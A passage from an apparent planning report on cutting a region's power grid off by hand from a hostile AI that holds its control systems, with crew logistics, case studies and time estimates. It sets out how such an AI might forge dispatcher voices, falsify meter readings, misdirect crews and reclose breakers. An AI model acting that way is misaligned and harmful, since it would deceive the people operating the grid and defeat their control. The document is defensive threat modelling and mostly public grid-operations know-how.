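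His argument relies heavily on what a very capable AI might do, such as building new routes through the machines it controls, which nobody has tested. A partial shutdown could also be more useful than it first appears. Copying a one-terabyte model takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second but about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second, so forcing an AI onto slow links would delay its spread. Slow links would do little to protect a substation, because a command to open a breaker is tiny and any satellite link can carry it.

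Vermeer deliberately leaves out local measures, such as dividing networks or cutting power to data centres, but says they are probably critical to any overall strategy. His doubts apply, on a smaller scale, to Northvale as a whole, where homes and businesses have mobile phones, private fibre and satellite dishes that no crew could collect. They don't apply to a utility that can list its 148 connections and send someone to each, so Northvale's crews would do better to isolate the utility's 42 sites than to try to seal the region's border.

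## Directing field crews without SCADA or trusted communications

Crews visiting 42 sites need someone to tell them where to go and when to act. Control room operators also depend on the crews' reports, because without SCADA they know only what people at the equipment tell them. The 2017 study by FERC staff and NERC on restarting the grid without SCADA is probably the best public account of how power companies would organise this.

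### How eight companies would run a grid by phone

The study began in autumn 2016, after an attack on Ukrainian power companies showed that operators might need another way to run a grid. The team looked for competent companies that had been through blackouts, hurricanes or severe winters, and all eight it approached agreed to take part. It read their plans, visited each company and discussed several kinds of failure, from the loss of RTUs over a wide area to a complete loss of SCADA.

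All eight companies said they could still carry out their restoration plans, though they would need more people. The team had picked strong companies, so a typical utility might do worse.

None of them planned to keep people at every substation. One company sorted its sites like this:

- Base substations have skilled staff around the clock.
- Route substations get visits from crews who drive fixed routes out from each base.
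- Other substations get a visit only if there is a reason, such as storm damage.

Some companies also keep call-out lists, which show whom to call, what each person can do and which substations need staff. One company thought it could improve its list by assigning named people to specific sites. Others found that holidays and illness made such a list hard to keep up to date, so they preferred several qualified people for each area. Against a hostile AI, named assignments are probably worth the trouble, because someone who already knows where to go doesn't need a phone call. It helps that the companies' field staff live near the substations they would go to. Field staff at one company always carry the restoration procedures in their vehicles.

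Few people are allowed to operate the switches, so some companies would move them on as soon as they finished at a site. Staff who normally maintain or build lines would take over the meter readings. The same arrangement would suit Northvale's East line, where someone has to stay to make sure the breaker doesn't close again.

In the control room, staff would track the grid on paper. Some companies appoint "pinners", who mark each breaker and line on a printed diagram with coloured pins or pens. One company has a paper map of its whole network with magnetic markers. A "communicator" sorts reports from the field, scribes keep the log, and spare supervisors talk to other grid operators, so the people directing the switching can concentrate on it.

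Units can cause mistakes because substation meters generally show amperes, while control rooms work in megawatts. Operators therefore keep conversion tables. If the East line runs at 110 kilovolts, the panel would show its 60 MW as roughly 315 amperes.

### Shifts, batteries and roads

FERC staff found that most companies would use 12-hour shifts, with a maximum of 16 hours in an emergency. Many substations have heating and a cot or two, but few have enough food, water or toilets for shifts that long. Nearby hotels may have no electricity.

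The companies typically design substation batteries to last at least eight hours, and crews can make them last longer by switching off anything they don't need. If Northvale blacked out at noon, batteries might start to fail at 8 p.m., four hours before the first shift ended. Some companies have permanent generators at their most important substations, and several have portable ones. All eight companies expected that recovery from a widespread blackout could take more than a day, and even longer without SCADA.

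Most of the companies expected heavy traffic to delay their crews, and one had arranged for helicopters in case the roads became impassable. Crews can be hard to find even on an ordinary day. The *November 13 Wyoming Disturbance Report* from WECC, the regional reliability body, describes a line outage planned for 8 a.m. when the utility had no field staff for it until noon.

Chile's blackout of February 2025 gives some idea of how a partial loss of SCADA affects recovery. According to Velar's *Chilean Grid Blackout of February 2025*, one of the largest transmission companies lost its SCADA for three hours, which delayed the work. Several regional restoration centres also could no longer monitor their equipment. Chile still restored 90% of regulated demand in nine hours and all demand within 24. That is encouraging, but the company soon got its SCADA back and nobody was trying to stop the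 repairs.

Companies can't run a grid by hand for long. Galloway (2018), in *Written Testimony*, gave the US Senate a study by the North American Transmission Forum, an association of grid companies that he headed. The study calls manual operation a "spare tire" and the staff who take readings human remote terminal units. It warns that companies couldn't operate this way indefinitely, partly because they would need the same staff for repairs.

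### Isolating a live grid is a different job

The eight companies were planning how to restart a dead grid. Splitting up a live one is easier in some ways, because substation batteries keep charging, traffic lights and fuel pumps work, and mobile masts have power. The eight-hour limit matters only if a substation loses its supply.

Mistakes do more harm on a live grid than in a blackout, when opening the wrong breaker interrupts nothing. In a live substation, the same mistake can cut off a town or overload another line. Crews also have to agree with the power stations on when to open the last tie line.

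FERC staff assumed that SCADA would be unavailable. They didn't examine false readings or forged orders, and some of the practices they describe would be risky against an AI. Some companies were considering typing crews' readings into the SCADA display so that operators could use their normal screens. Others have technicians read voltages from digital relays, or track reserves in a spreadsheet. An AI that controlled those systems could alter the figures or use them to locate the crews. Keeping the records on paper would be slower but would prevent the AI from altering them.

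### False readings

The closest thing to a test of hostile conditions is RADICS, a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. According to DARPA's *Technologies to Rapidly Restore the Electrical Grid after Cyberattack Come Online* (2021), utility volunteers took part in seven exercises between 2017 and 2020. They tried to restart a small, purpose-built grid on Plum Island, New York, while a team of human hackers attacked it. Walter Weiss, who ran the programme, said an attack can "make the grid not tell you the truth". For example, a screen might show that a dead substation has power, so nobody goes to restore it.

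CyberScoop's *Mock grid, real threats* describes the November 2018 exercise. An engineer, Gary Seifert, walked from substation to substation in the rain to check the readings, and said that some of the grid's 40 or 50 breakers were compromised. The participants sometimes mistook normal activity for an attack. Near the end, the organisers released a data-wiping attack that forced the participants to rebuild many of their network settings. Newman (2018) reports that another attack that week tripped the breakers in all seven low-voltage substations, and the teams had to start again.

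In Energy Cast's *Intelligence Island*, a utility participant said his team had made very little progress in a week on the island. The organisers wanted the exercises to be hard, so the team's pace doesn't predict how long a real utility would take. But Seifert could walk between his substations, while Northvale's crews would have to drive.

The countermeasure is to have people read mechanical indicators and independent meters at the equipment. This takes perhaps five to ten minutes per site, plus the drive. A single reading can still be wrong, so the control room should compare several:

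- The flow on a line should be nearly the same at both ends. If Northvale's crew reads 60 MW coming in on the East line and the neighbour's crew reads 20 MW going out, one of the meters is wrong.
- The power entering a busbar should equal the power leaving it.
- Two power stations on the same grid should report almost the same frequency. If the difference persists, either one meter is wrong or the grid has split.

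An AI could invent screen readings that pass all these tests. It would have much more trouble matching them to meters it doesn't control.

Engineers can quickly compare a few readings by hand, but DARPA says that without their usual control software, they can spend weeks building a model of a whole grid by hand from incomplete data. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University wrote a program that does this in seconds or minutes on an ordinary laptop. A utility could keep such a laptop permanently off its network.

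### Forged orders

When SCADA fails, people have to do its work by voice. In the industry survey that Galloway presented, companies ranked 11 capabilities they would need without SCADA. Voice contact with other organisations came first and voice contact with their own staff second, ahead of any other way of monitoring or controlling the transmission system. ERCOT (2026), the Texas grid operator, puts a control centre's complete loss of voice communications for 30 minutes in the same event category as an unplanned island of 1,000 to 4,999 MW.

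An AI that has lost SCADA could exploit this dependence by persuading people to operate breakers for it. Software can imitate a voice from a short recording, and control rooms commonly record their calls, so an AI inside a utility's computers might have years of samples. It could order three crews to open Northvale's tie lines at once, leaving the region 120 MW short. It could also tell the crew on the East line that the emergency was over and they should close the breaker.

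Control rooms already use repeat-back, in which the worker repeats each instruction and the dispatcher confirms it. This takes about 20 seconds per step. It catches mishearing but doesn't expose someone impersonating the dispatcher, because an impostor can also say "correct."

It is better for the worker to hang up and call the control room back on a number from a printed card, which takes about two minutes if someone answers. This defeats a caller who has faked the number on the worker's screen, but not an AI that controls the telephone exchange, because the AI could answer the call itself. Many companies' desk phones now run on software in the office network, so the worker should ideally call back on a different system, such as the company's radio.

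A shared code word is quick to check, but it becomes useless once the AI has overheard it. Printed lists of single-use codes solve this problem, but they don't stop the AI from changing the order that comes with a code. If the dispatcher tells the crew to open the East line and reads out a valid code, an AI intercepting the call could repeat the code in the dispatcher's voice and change the order to "stay where you are".

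The utility can prevent an AI from changing an order by printing a different code for each action. If 4471 means "open the East line breaker" and 9026 means "close the East line breaker", an AI that hears 4471 can't turn it into an order to close the breaker, though it can still block the call. Crews need codes for their reports too, because an AI could call the dispatcher, imitate a worker and say that a closed breaker is open.

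Checking a code takes about 30 seconds. Preparing the lists beforehand takes longer, because someone has to print them on a computer that has never been on the network, deliver them by hand and replace any that go missing.

As a rough guess, call-back, a code and repeat-back would together add five to six minutes to an eight-step order, which is short compared with the 30 to 75 minutes a crew might spend at the site. The added time matters more to the dispatcher, who can speak to only one crew at a time, because it limits how many crews one person can direct.

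### Misdirected crews

An AI could waste a crew's time without imitating anyone, by changing the address in a work order or reporting a false emergency at the far end of the region. A crew that drove 40 minutes in the wrong direction and back would lose 80 minutes, so a two-minute call to check would be worth making.

The simplest defence is a rule that crews go to their assigned substation and stay there unless they receive an order with a valid code. This adds time only when an assignment is wrong, for example because a road has flooded, and the control room has to spend a few minutes authenticating the change.

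Orders to close a breaker deserve the strictest check, because closing is more dangerous than opening and could undo the isolation. If there is time, someone the crew knows could deliver these orders on paper.

### Blocked phones

Phones may fail even if nobody attacks them. NERC's *Lessons Learned Posted* (2026) lists one recent case in which poor oversight of contractors led to a loss of telecommunications. Utility Dive reports that power companies need telephones to restore electricity, which telephone companies themselves depend on. According to heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*, several distribution companies had trouble communicating with large grid users after the April 2025 blackout. One user told LACNIC, the Latin American internet registry, that during the Chilean blackout his mobile internet worked normally for about three hours and then came and went.

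Utilities therefore plan several layers of backup communications. The US Department of Energy invites organisations to review their primary, alternate, contingency and emergency systems in a September 2026 communications drill, announced in CESER's *Connected Under Pressure* (2026). FERC staff suggest agreeing in advance on the order in which to use them, for example landline, then radio, then satellite phone. The companies in the study preferred to own their backup radio systems because they expected the public mobile network to be overloaded. They also worried about satellite phones, because too many people might try to use them at once and the delay on the line makes conversation harder.

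These layers protect better against breakdowns than against an AI, which might control more than one of them. T&D World's *Situational Awareness for Black Start Recovery* warns that after a severe cyberattack utilities might have to restart the grid without power, phones or the internet. On Plum Island, the National Guard supplied radios, and DARPA's researchers built emergency networks separate from the ones under attack. Simple handheld radios that connect directly to each other need no central computer, but their range is short. Anyone can also listen in, so crews would still need their codes. The last resort is a courier, who might need half an hour to reach a substation and another half hour to bring back the reply.

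### Orders that need no call

A standing written order tells a crew what to do if nobody can reach them. One company in the FERC study has a similar rule for blackouts. If the control room is slow to call, staff at the power stations that can start without outside electricity start their generators anyway, but connect nothing to the grid until the control room tells them to. This is sensible because running a generator on its own does little harm, whereas connecting it at the wrong moment could cause damage.

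The main danger is that an AI can choose when the phones fail. If Northvale's crews had orders to open all the tie lines after an hour of silence, the AI could cut off the region just by blocking calls. Standing orders should therefore start with steps that do little harm if the alarm is false. Crews could drive to their substations, take local control of the breakers and read the meters. Staff at the control centres could unplug the six cables that carry commands to the substations once people are there to take over.

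Opening the last tie line is harder to arrange without a call, because the crew has to know that the region is ready. The tie's own meter can show this. Once the other two lines are open, the flow on the third equals the region's shortfall or surplus. The order could require power stations to raise their output at 2 p.m. and distribution crews to disconnect certain customers at 2:30. From 3 p.m., the crew at the tie would open it if the flow was below 10 MW, and wait if it wasn't. This would require watches that don't set themselves over a network and a meter that doesn't depend on a relay.

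The times below are estimates for Northvale.

| What the AI might do | Countermeasure | Time it adds | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show false readings | Read meters and mechanical indicators on site | 5–10 minutes, plus the drive | The panel meter may really be a relay's display |
| Imitate a dispatcher | Call back on a printed number | About 2 minutes | The AI may control the telephone exchange |
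| Change an order during a call | Use a one-time code for each action | About 30 seconds | Someone may have copied the list |
| Distort an instruction | Repeat it back | About 20 seconds per step | An impostor can confirm it |
| Send a crew to the wrong site | Stay at the assigned site unless a coded order arrives | None, or a few minutes for a real change | The assignment may be out of date |
| Block the phones | Use radio, then a courier | Minutes by radio, about an hour for a courier's round trip | The courier may get stuck in traffic |
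| Block every call | Follow a standing written order | The waiting period in the order | The situation may differ from the one planned for |

### Doors, keys, maps and fuel

Crews also use digital systems separate from the grid's controls. One company told FERC staff that a fuel contract is not enough in a blackout. The depot needs backup power for the pumps that fill its delivery trucks, and the trucks may be stuck behind an electric garage door.

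These systems can fail during an isolation even if the electricity stays on. Many of them check logins or fetch data over the office network, so cutting that network's links could lock crews out. An AI could also cancel an electronic key or delete a work order without touching the grid.

| System | What could happen | Paper or mechanical substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Card readers on doors and gates | Cards stop working | Metal keys in a sealed box at each depot |
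| Electronic padlocks and keys | A key loses its authorisation or charge | Ordinary padlocks, with bolt cutters as a last resort |
| Phone maps and navigation | The route is missing or wrong | Printed road maps showing each substation and its gate |
| Work orders on a tablet | The order disappears or changes | Numbered paper orders with a box to tick for each step |
| Wiring diagrams on a server | Crews can't open them, or can't trust them | Dated paper copies at the substation |
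| Call-out software | Nobody receives the alert | A printed list of names, phone numbers and home addresses |
| Fuel pumps and payment cards | Vehicles can't refuel | Full tanks, a hand pump at the depot and some cash |
| Electric garage doors | Vehicles can't leave | A manual release that staff know how to use |
| Spreadsheets and electronic logs | Figures disappear or change | Printed forms, conversion tables and a calculator |

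Most of these substitutes are cheap, but they go out of date. A substation may get a new breaker while the diagram in its cabinet still shows the old one, and a worker may move house without anyone updating the list. Metal keys are also harder to secure than access cards, because a utility can cancel a lost card in seconds but has to change the locks after losing a key.

Control centre staff should collect the keys, maps, code lists and diagrams before they disconnect the network, because the printer, the drawing store and the door to the key cabinet may all depend on it.

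## How many crews and how much time manual isolation takes

There doesn't seem to be a recorded case of people cutting a region out of a live grid by hand while an opponent held its controls. Two emergencies are similar enough to provide some numbers. In Ukraine in 2015, crews restored power from inside the substations after attackers took over the control rooms. In California in 2010, a gas company had to send people out to close two valves while a burst pipeline burned.

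### Ukraine, December 2015

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut off about 225,000 customers of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine. They had probably been inside the companies' networks for more than six months, and opened the breakers with stolen logins and the companies' own control software. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, a US government alert, blames the Russian state and relies on interviews with staff. E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) also draws on samples of the malicious software and some SCADA logs, and rates the attack as confirmed.

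The afternoon and evening went roughly like this, in local time:

- At about 3:30 p.m., operators at Chernivtsioblenergo saw their cursors move by themselves and open breakers, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022). At about the same time, the attackers began sending commands to Kyivoblenergo's breakers from a control program of their own.
- About 30 minutes later, the cursors started moving at Prykarpattyaoblenergo.
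- At 4:30, the intrusion at Kyivoblenergo ended, according to the company's notice to customers, which SANS's *Confirmation of a Coordinated Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* reproduces.
- At 6:00, one control centre lost its backup power and couldn't restart its system, as Sobczak and Behr (2016), in *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert*, report.
- At 6:56, Kyivoblenergo had all its customers back.
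- Within about six hours of the attack, the other two companies had restored supply too.

Kyivoblenergo lost 30 substations, seven at 110 kilovolts and 23 at 35 kilovolts, which supplied about 80,000 customers. For all three companies together, E-ISAC gives a total of at least 27 substations but suspects that this is too low, which it must be if Kyivoblenergo lost 30. Idaho National Laboratory's total of more than 50 is probably the better figure for planning.

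Field staff drove to the substations, switched them to manual mode and closed the breakers by hand. Communications were poor because the attackers had also arranged for a telephone exchange to lose its backup power. None of these accounts gives the number of crews involved.

The companies restored power quickly, but more than two months later they were still running the substations by hand because they couldn't operate the breakers remotely. SANS says only that they put staff at the substations that needed them. If they had kept two people at each of 50 substations for two shifts a day, they would have needed 200 people a day, or about 12,000 shifts over two months.

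Six hours isn't a safe planning figure for Northvale. The Ukrainian crews were closing breakers to restore power, so they knew at once that each one had worked because the lights came on. A crew isolating a region has to make sure each breaker stays open after everyone has left.

The crews also had some luck. The attackers had destroyed the software in the small converters that carried commands to the substations, which E-ISAC calls "blowing the bridges". This stopped the companies from closing the breakers remotely, but it presumably also stopped the attackers from opening them again. An AI trying to reopen breakers after crews closed them would leave the converters working.

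Much of the trouble after the first outages also seems to have come from what the attackers had prepared in advance. For example, they had scheduled the backup power supplies to disconnect. Nothing in these accounts suggests that they watched where the crews went and responded. CISA advises companies to plan for something worse, a control system that actively works against safe operation.

Old equipment that crews could still work by hand probably explains part of the fast recovery. SANS warns that utilities that rely more on automation may not be able to restore large parts of their systems this way. But E-ISAC thinks the three companies were attractive targets because they had automated enough for someone to open breakers remotely at many substations. They also still had staff who knew what to do without the screens. Phil Tonkin, who managed protection and control at National Grid at the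 time, writes in Dragos' *10 Years Since the First Ukraine Power Grid Attack* that operators still need to control the grid from dispatch centres, so other companies have the same exposure. It is harder to find out whether their staff could also work without the screens.

### San Bruno, September 2010

On 9 September 2010, a 30-inch gas pipeline ruptured in San Bruno, just south of San Francisco. The gas caught fire, killed eight people and destroyed 37 homes. The fire department set up a command post within 10 minutes, but firefighters couldn't put the fire out until somebody stopped the gas. The pipeline's owner, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), had no automatic or remotely controlled valves on that line, so a crew had to drive to the valves and close them.

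PHMSA, the US pipeline safety regulator, puts the rupture at 6:11 p.m. CPUC, California's utilities regulator, says PG&E sent a crew at 6:45, which closed the nearest upstream valve at about 7:20 and the nearest downstream valve at about 7:40. By those times, the second valve was closed 89 minutes after the rupture. A later CPUC document gives 95 minutes, citing the federal accident report, NTSB's *Pacific Gas and Electric Company Natural Gas Transmission Pipeline Rupture and Fire* (2011), but the difference doesn't matter here.

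The breakdown is more useful than the total:

| Stage | Minutes |
|---|---|
| From the rupture to sending a crew | 34 |
| From sending the crew to closing the first valve | 35 |
| From the first valve to the second | 20 |

More than a third of the time had passed before PG&E sent anyone. If it had sent two crews at 6:45, one to each valve, they might have finished by 7:20, but deciding sooner would have saved even more time. The NTSB lists PG&E's flawed emergency procedures and the missing valves among the things that made the accident worse.

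PG&E officials testified that they could have shut off the gas in 20 minutes with a remote valve, according to LAist, a Los Angeles news site. A member of Congress whose district included San Bruno introduced a bill to make pipeline companies install remote or automatic valves. These valves are a sensible precaution against burst pipes, but each one is another device that an AI could operate, so a company that installs one should make sure a person can still close it by hand.

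San Bruno is an easier case than Northvale because there were only two valves to close and nothing tried to reopen them. A huge fire also made the emergency obvious, yet PG&E took 34 minutes to send a crew. If an AI kept the control room's screens looking normal, hours could pass before anyone called the crews.

### A formula for the time

A rough estimate of the time it takes to visit every site is:

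T = m + ceil(N/C) × (t + s)

- N is the number of sites, and C is the number of crews.
- m is the mobilisation time, from the alarm until the crews set off.
- t is the travel time to each site.
- s is the switching time at each site.

"Ceil" means rounding up to the next whole number. If 10 crews cover 30 sites, each crew makes three visits. Adding an eleventh crew doesn't shorten the total time, because some crews still have to make three visits.

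The table uses illustrative inputs of 60 minutes for mobilisation, 40 for travel and 20 for switching.

| Sites | Crews | Calculation in minutes | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 on a boundary | 6 | 60 + 1 × 60 | 2 hours |
| 30 | 10 | 60 + 3 × 60 | 4 hours |
| 1,000 | 100 | 60 + 10 × 60 | 11 hours |

If each crew has two authorised people, the three cases need 12, 20 and 200 people.

Data from San Bruno and the 2016 outage near Kyiv can replace two of the three inputs. At San Bruno, PG&E took 34 minutes to send its crew. The planning range from the Kyiv outage is 30 to 75 minutes of work per substation. The third input, travel time, depends on local roads and stays at 40 minutes.

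| Sites and crews | Illustrative inputs | m = 34, s = 30 | m = 34, s = 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 sites, 6 crews | 2 h | 1 h 44 min | 2 h 29 min |
| 30 sites, 10 crews | 4 h | 4 h 4 min | 6 h 19 min |
| 1,000 sites, 100 crews | 11 h | 12 h 14 min | 19 h 44 min |

So the illustrative figures are about right if the work at each site goes smoothly, but far too low for the largest case if it doesn't. The 34 minutes is probably too short as well, because it is the time one company took to send one crew, and assembling 100 crews on a holiday evening would take longer.

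The formula can also roughly estimate the crew numbers missing from the Ukrainian accounts. Kyivoblenergo's first substations lost power at about 3:35 p.m., and its last customers got power back at 6:56, 201 minutes later. Allowing 60 minutes for mobilisation leaves 141, enough for each crew to make two one-hour visits, so the company would have needed at least 15 crews to reach 30 substations. If the crews couldn't set off until an hour after the intrusion ended at 4:30, each had time for only one visit, and the company would have needed 30 crews.

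Both numbers could be too high, because some substations may already have had someone on site and others may have been only a few minutes apart. Even so, a quick recovery seems to have taken dozens of people at this one company, and Northvale's utilities might not have that many people authorised to switch.

### Which input matters most

Each row doubles one input to show how it affects the hours needed for isolation. Doubling the number of crews, in the last row, reduces the time, while doubling any of the other inputs increases it.

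| Change | 6 sites, 6 crews | 30 sites, 10 crews | 1,000 sites, 100 crews |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 2 h | 4 h | 11 h |
| Mobilisation takes 120 minutes | 3 h | 5 h | 12 h |
| Travel takes 80 minutes | 2 h 40 min | 6 h | 17 h 40 min |
| Switching takes 40 minutes | 2 h 20 min | 5 h | 14 h 20 min |
| Twice as many crews | 2 h | 3 h | 6 h |

When every site has its own crew, mobilisation time matters most and extra crews don't help. A utility with six boundary substations and six crews would gain more from sending those crews out faster than from training six more.

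With 1,000 sites, the total time depends mostly on the number of sites per crew. This is the one input responders can change during the emergency, because they can shorten the list of sites. Shortening it from 1,000 sites to 100 cuts the time from 11 hours to two with the same 100 crews. No plausible improvement in driving or switching would save as much time. Spending an hour deciding which 100 sites matter would be well worth it, provided the choice is right.

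Travel comes next, because every visit requires it. Crews can reduce it by working outwards along one road instead of crossing the region for each order. Placing crews near their substations in advance would help even more, since the first drive might take 10 minutes instead of 40.

The formula assumes every visit takes the average time, so it underestimates how long the whole job takes, which depends on the slowest crew. Suppose each visit has a 10% chance of an extra hour's delay, because of a locked gate, a traffic jam or a jammed switch, and the delays are independent. If six crews make one visit each at Northvale, there is a 47% chance that at least one is late and the boundary isn't open within the planned two hours. With 30 visits, the chance of at least one delay is 96%.

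In the larger cases, crews that finish early could take over sites from crews that are stuck. But control room staff would have to know which crews were stuck and send new orders that the crews could trust.

### Waiting for a dispatcher

Each of the thousand sites needs its own order. If an order takes five minutes to read out and confirm, 10 dispatchers can issue all of them in 500 minutes, or 8.3 hours. This fits within the crews' 11 hours, as long as the calls don't all arrive together.

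Crews would probably have to wait for dispatchers at the start, because a hundred crews would reach their first sites at about the same time. If they all called for their orders then, the last 10 would wait 45 minutes for an answer. Dispatchers could avoid most of the queue by starting the calls while crews were still getting ready.

The number of dispatchers also limits how much time extra crews save. Going from 100 crews to 200 cuts the crews' time to six hours, but dispatchers still need 8.3 hours to give the orders, so about half the time saved is lost. The utility would also have to add dispatchers who know the grid well enough to notice when an order will cut off a hospital or overload a line.

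Five minutes per site may also be too short, because the identity checks and repeat-back could take all of it, leaving no time for the order or the crew's report. At 10 minutes per site, 10 dispatchers would need 16.7 hours, and the crews would spend much of the day waiting outside substations.

The simplest way to reduce the dispatchers' workload is to give crews written orders. A crew with 10 sites could collect its orders at the depot and call only if something at a site didn't match them. If one site in five needed a five-minute call, the dispatchers' work would fall from 500 minutes to 100. However, dispatchers would get fewer reports from the field, and they would still have to direct anything that depended on timing, such as opening the last tie line.

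None of this matters much at 30 sites, because a single dispatcher could give 30 orders in two and a half hours, less than the four hours the crews need.

### People to hold the sites

Keeping two people at every substation around the clock, in 12-hour shifts, takes four people per site each day. Thirty sites need 120 people and 1,000 sites need 4,000. If everyone works five days in seven, the totals rise to 168 and 5,600.

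Twenty people can open 30 sites in an afternoon, but holding those sites takes six times as many. For 1,000 sites, holding takes 20 times as many people as opening. A plan that counts only the crews needed to open the breakers therefore leaves out most of the labour.

Where a crew has locked the disconnectors open and disabled their motors, periodic visits to check that nothing has changed could replace a permanent guard. If each check takes 10 minutes and the drive to each site takes 40, one crew can visit 14 sites in a 12-hour shift.

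| | People a day for 30 sites | People a day for 1,000 sites |
|---|---|---|
| Two people always at each site | 120 | 4,000 |
| Two-person patrols that visit each site once a shift | 12 | 288 |

Securing each site properly slows the work at the start. If it takes 60 minutes per site instead of the 20 needed for a quick job, the 30-site case takes six hours instead of four, and the 1,000-site case takes 17 hours and 40 minutes instead of 11 hours. Patrols may also take about 12 hours to discover a problem. For a large isolation, this approach still seems worthwhile, since few regions could find 4,000 suitable people for even a day. For six boundary substations, which need only 24 people a day, leaving someone at each is probably better.

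The busiest substations would also need staff to read meters and respond to faults if the utility has cut all its data links. The Ukrainian companies had this problem for more than two months, even though they had already restored the grid. C4ISRNET's *How a power grid got hacked* (2017) attributes part of the difficulty to damaged operators' terminals, which kept staff from repairing the substation devices remotely. Northvale could have the same problem if responders found that the AI had altered hundreds of devices and had to replace them one by one.

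### If the breakers close again

The estimates so far assume one visit is enough. If the AI closes some of the breakers after the crews leave, the crews have to come back.

If one visit in five fails in this way, including repeat visits, 30 sites need an average of 37.5 visits and 1,000 sites need 1,250. With the original inputs, the total time rises from four hours to five for 30 sites, and from 11 hours to 14 for 1,000. If half of all visits fail, the crews still finish, but they take seven hours for 30 sites and 21 hours for 1,000.

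The crews may never finish if the AI can keep closing breakers. With the original inputs, 100 crews open about 100 breakers an hour. Suppose the AI closes a fifth of all the open breakers every hour. When 500 are open, it closes 100 an hour, which cancels the crews' work. The crews would never get much beyond 500 of the 1,000 sites, however long they worked.

Crews would do better to leave each site in a state that the AI can't undo than to work faster. If this took an hour per site, the 100 crews would secure only 60 sites an hour, but all 60 would stay secure, and the crews would finish in under 18 hours. The quick method looks better in the formula only because the formula doesn't account for work that the AI undoes.

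It is even better to take away the AI's means of closing the breakers before the crews start. At the Northvale utility with 40 substations, that means unplugging the six command cables at the two control centres. The attackers of Ukraine's grid unintentionally cut off their own control in a similar way when they destroyed the converters. Unplugging the cables won't stop copies of the AI that are already in the substations, but it takes only two people, so it is hard to think of a reason to skip it.

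Six crews at six boundary substations can wait for an agreed time and open their breakers within a few minutes of each other. An AI would have little warning, although it might notice when the crews put the breakers under local control. With 1,000 sites and 100 crews, the first breakers open two hours after the alarm and the last ones 11 hours after it, so the AI has nine hours to see what is happening and respond.

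The effect of a single failure depends on the purpose of the isolation. If crews switch off 1,000 separate installations and 50 come back on, 95% are still off. But if they open Northvale's three tie lines and one closes again, the region is still connected to the grid. The sudden reconnection could also damage generators if the region had drifted out of step with the outside grid.

### Texas, one utility and a whole country

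The grid that covers most of Texas is about the best case for cutting power ties, because it runs separately from the rest of the United States. It exchanges power with its neighbours only through a few direct-current links, two to the eastern US grid and the others to Mexico. Together they can carry roughly 1,200 MW, while demand has peaked at more than 85,000 MW. Losing all the imports at once would be about as serious as one large nuclear reactor tripping, which grid operators plan for.

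Texas is therefore close to the case with six sites and six crews. The converter stations are far from the big cities, so travel could take longer. With a two-hour drive, the estimate rises from two hours to three hours and 20 minutes. Crews would also have to check a few power stations near the edge of the grid that can connect to either side. This would isolate Texas only electrically. Crews at six sites could not also close its data links, which would number in the thousands.

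A utility could reasonably start with the 42 sites in the Northvale example. With the original inputs, visiting all of them would take 10 crews six hours or 21 crews three hours. Unplugging data cables doesn't require authorisation to operate high-voltage switches, so the utility could staff these crews with network engineers and other employees who know how to work safely in a substation. This might double or triple the number of crews available to unplug cables, but it wouldn't provide more crews to operate the breakers.

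Bonneville Power Administration has roughly 260 substations in a territory of about 300,000 square miles. If they were evenly spaced, they would be about 34 miles apart, a 45-minute drive at 45 miles an hour, which is close to the illustrative travel time of 40 minutes. Twenty-six crews could visit all of them in about 11 hours. Staffing every substation with two people on each of two shifts would take 1,040 people a day. But Bonneville would rarely need to visit every substation to isolate part of its grid, and that part might have only 10 or 20 substations on its edge.

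National figures give an upper limit, though nobody is likely to want to open every substation, because that would black out the country. CFR's older count for the United States was 55,000 substations, owned by about 3,300 utilities. With the original inputs, visiting all of them within 24 hours would take about 2,400 crews, or 4,800 people. Holding them all would take 220,000 people a day.

Each company authorises its own switching staff, and there doesn't seem to be a public total of qualified people. US labour statistics count around 25,000 people who repair equipment in power stations and substations, and more than 120,000 who work on power lines. Many of them aren't allowed to switch in a live substation, and some people who are allowed to, such as substation operators, probably fall into other categories. The country could plausibly find 4,800 people for a day, but not 220,000, even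 if it took every line worker away from repairs.

Dispatching would be less of a bottleneck than it looks from the national total, because each utility would direct its own crews. The average utility has about 17 substations, so one dispatcher could give all the orders in under an hour and a half, and a single crew could visit every site in 18 hours. But a big utility has hundreds of substations and a large staff, while a small rural cooperative might have three substations and only one person authorised to do the switching, who could be away.

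## Preparing and testing manual isolation in advance

A cooperative with one authorised switcher can't train a second one or rewire a substation during an emergency. Governments have begun asking companies to prepare for isolation, but they have state-backed hackers in mind, and most of their advice concerns data links.

### Plenty of advice and few obligations

In October 2025 the Australian Signals Directorate encouraged companies that run vital services to achieve two goals. The first is to be able to cut their vital operational technology (OT) off from the internet and all other networks for three months while keeping essential services going. The second is to be able to rebuild that OT completely and quickly. The agency expects that some companies will struggle at first, depending on their networks, business processes and staffing.

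CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, launched its own version on 5 May 2026. It tells operators to assume that in a conflict their phone, internet and vendor connections will be unreliable and that attackers will already have some access to their OT. The aim is safe operation in isolation "for weeks to months", as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive. CISA also wants operators to practise replacing systems or switching to manual operation in case isolation fails. The joint technical guidance on cutting network links followed in July.

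Three months of isolation is less demanding than it sounds, because the company's own SCADA can keep working and its power ties can stay closed. If an AI controls the SCADA, the company has to operate by hand, and neither programme seems to set a minimum time for that.

Crowell & Moring's *CISA’s “CI Fortify” Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, says the US programme isn't binding but could count against a company in litigation, insurance disputes or regulatory examinations. The firm sells advice on such matters, but its prediction is plausible.

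The binding rules in North America are narrower. NERC's standards require transmission companies to have a plan for restarting the grid after a blackout. Field switching staff with unusual tasks under that plan must get at least two hours of training every two calendar years. No rule seems to require a company to show that it can open its tie lines by hand while someone else controls its computers.

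CISA has started pilot assessments of how well operators could work in isolation, but the regional offices that support them have lost many staff. The agency had permission to hire 329 people for critical vacancies, but in September *CISA Cuts Critical Infrastructure Security Resources* (Alger, 2026) reported that budget cuts would make it roll back services for critical infrastructure. Utilities probably shouldn't wait for a federal assessment to find their problems.

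### What to build, and what it costs

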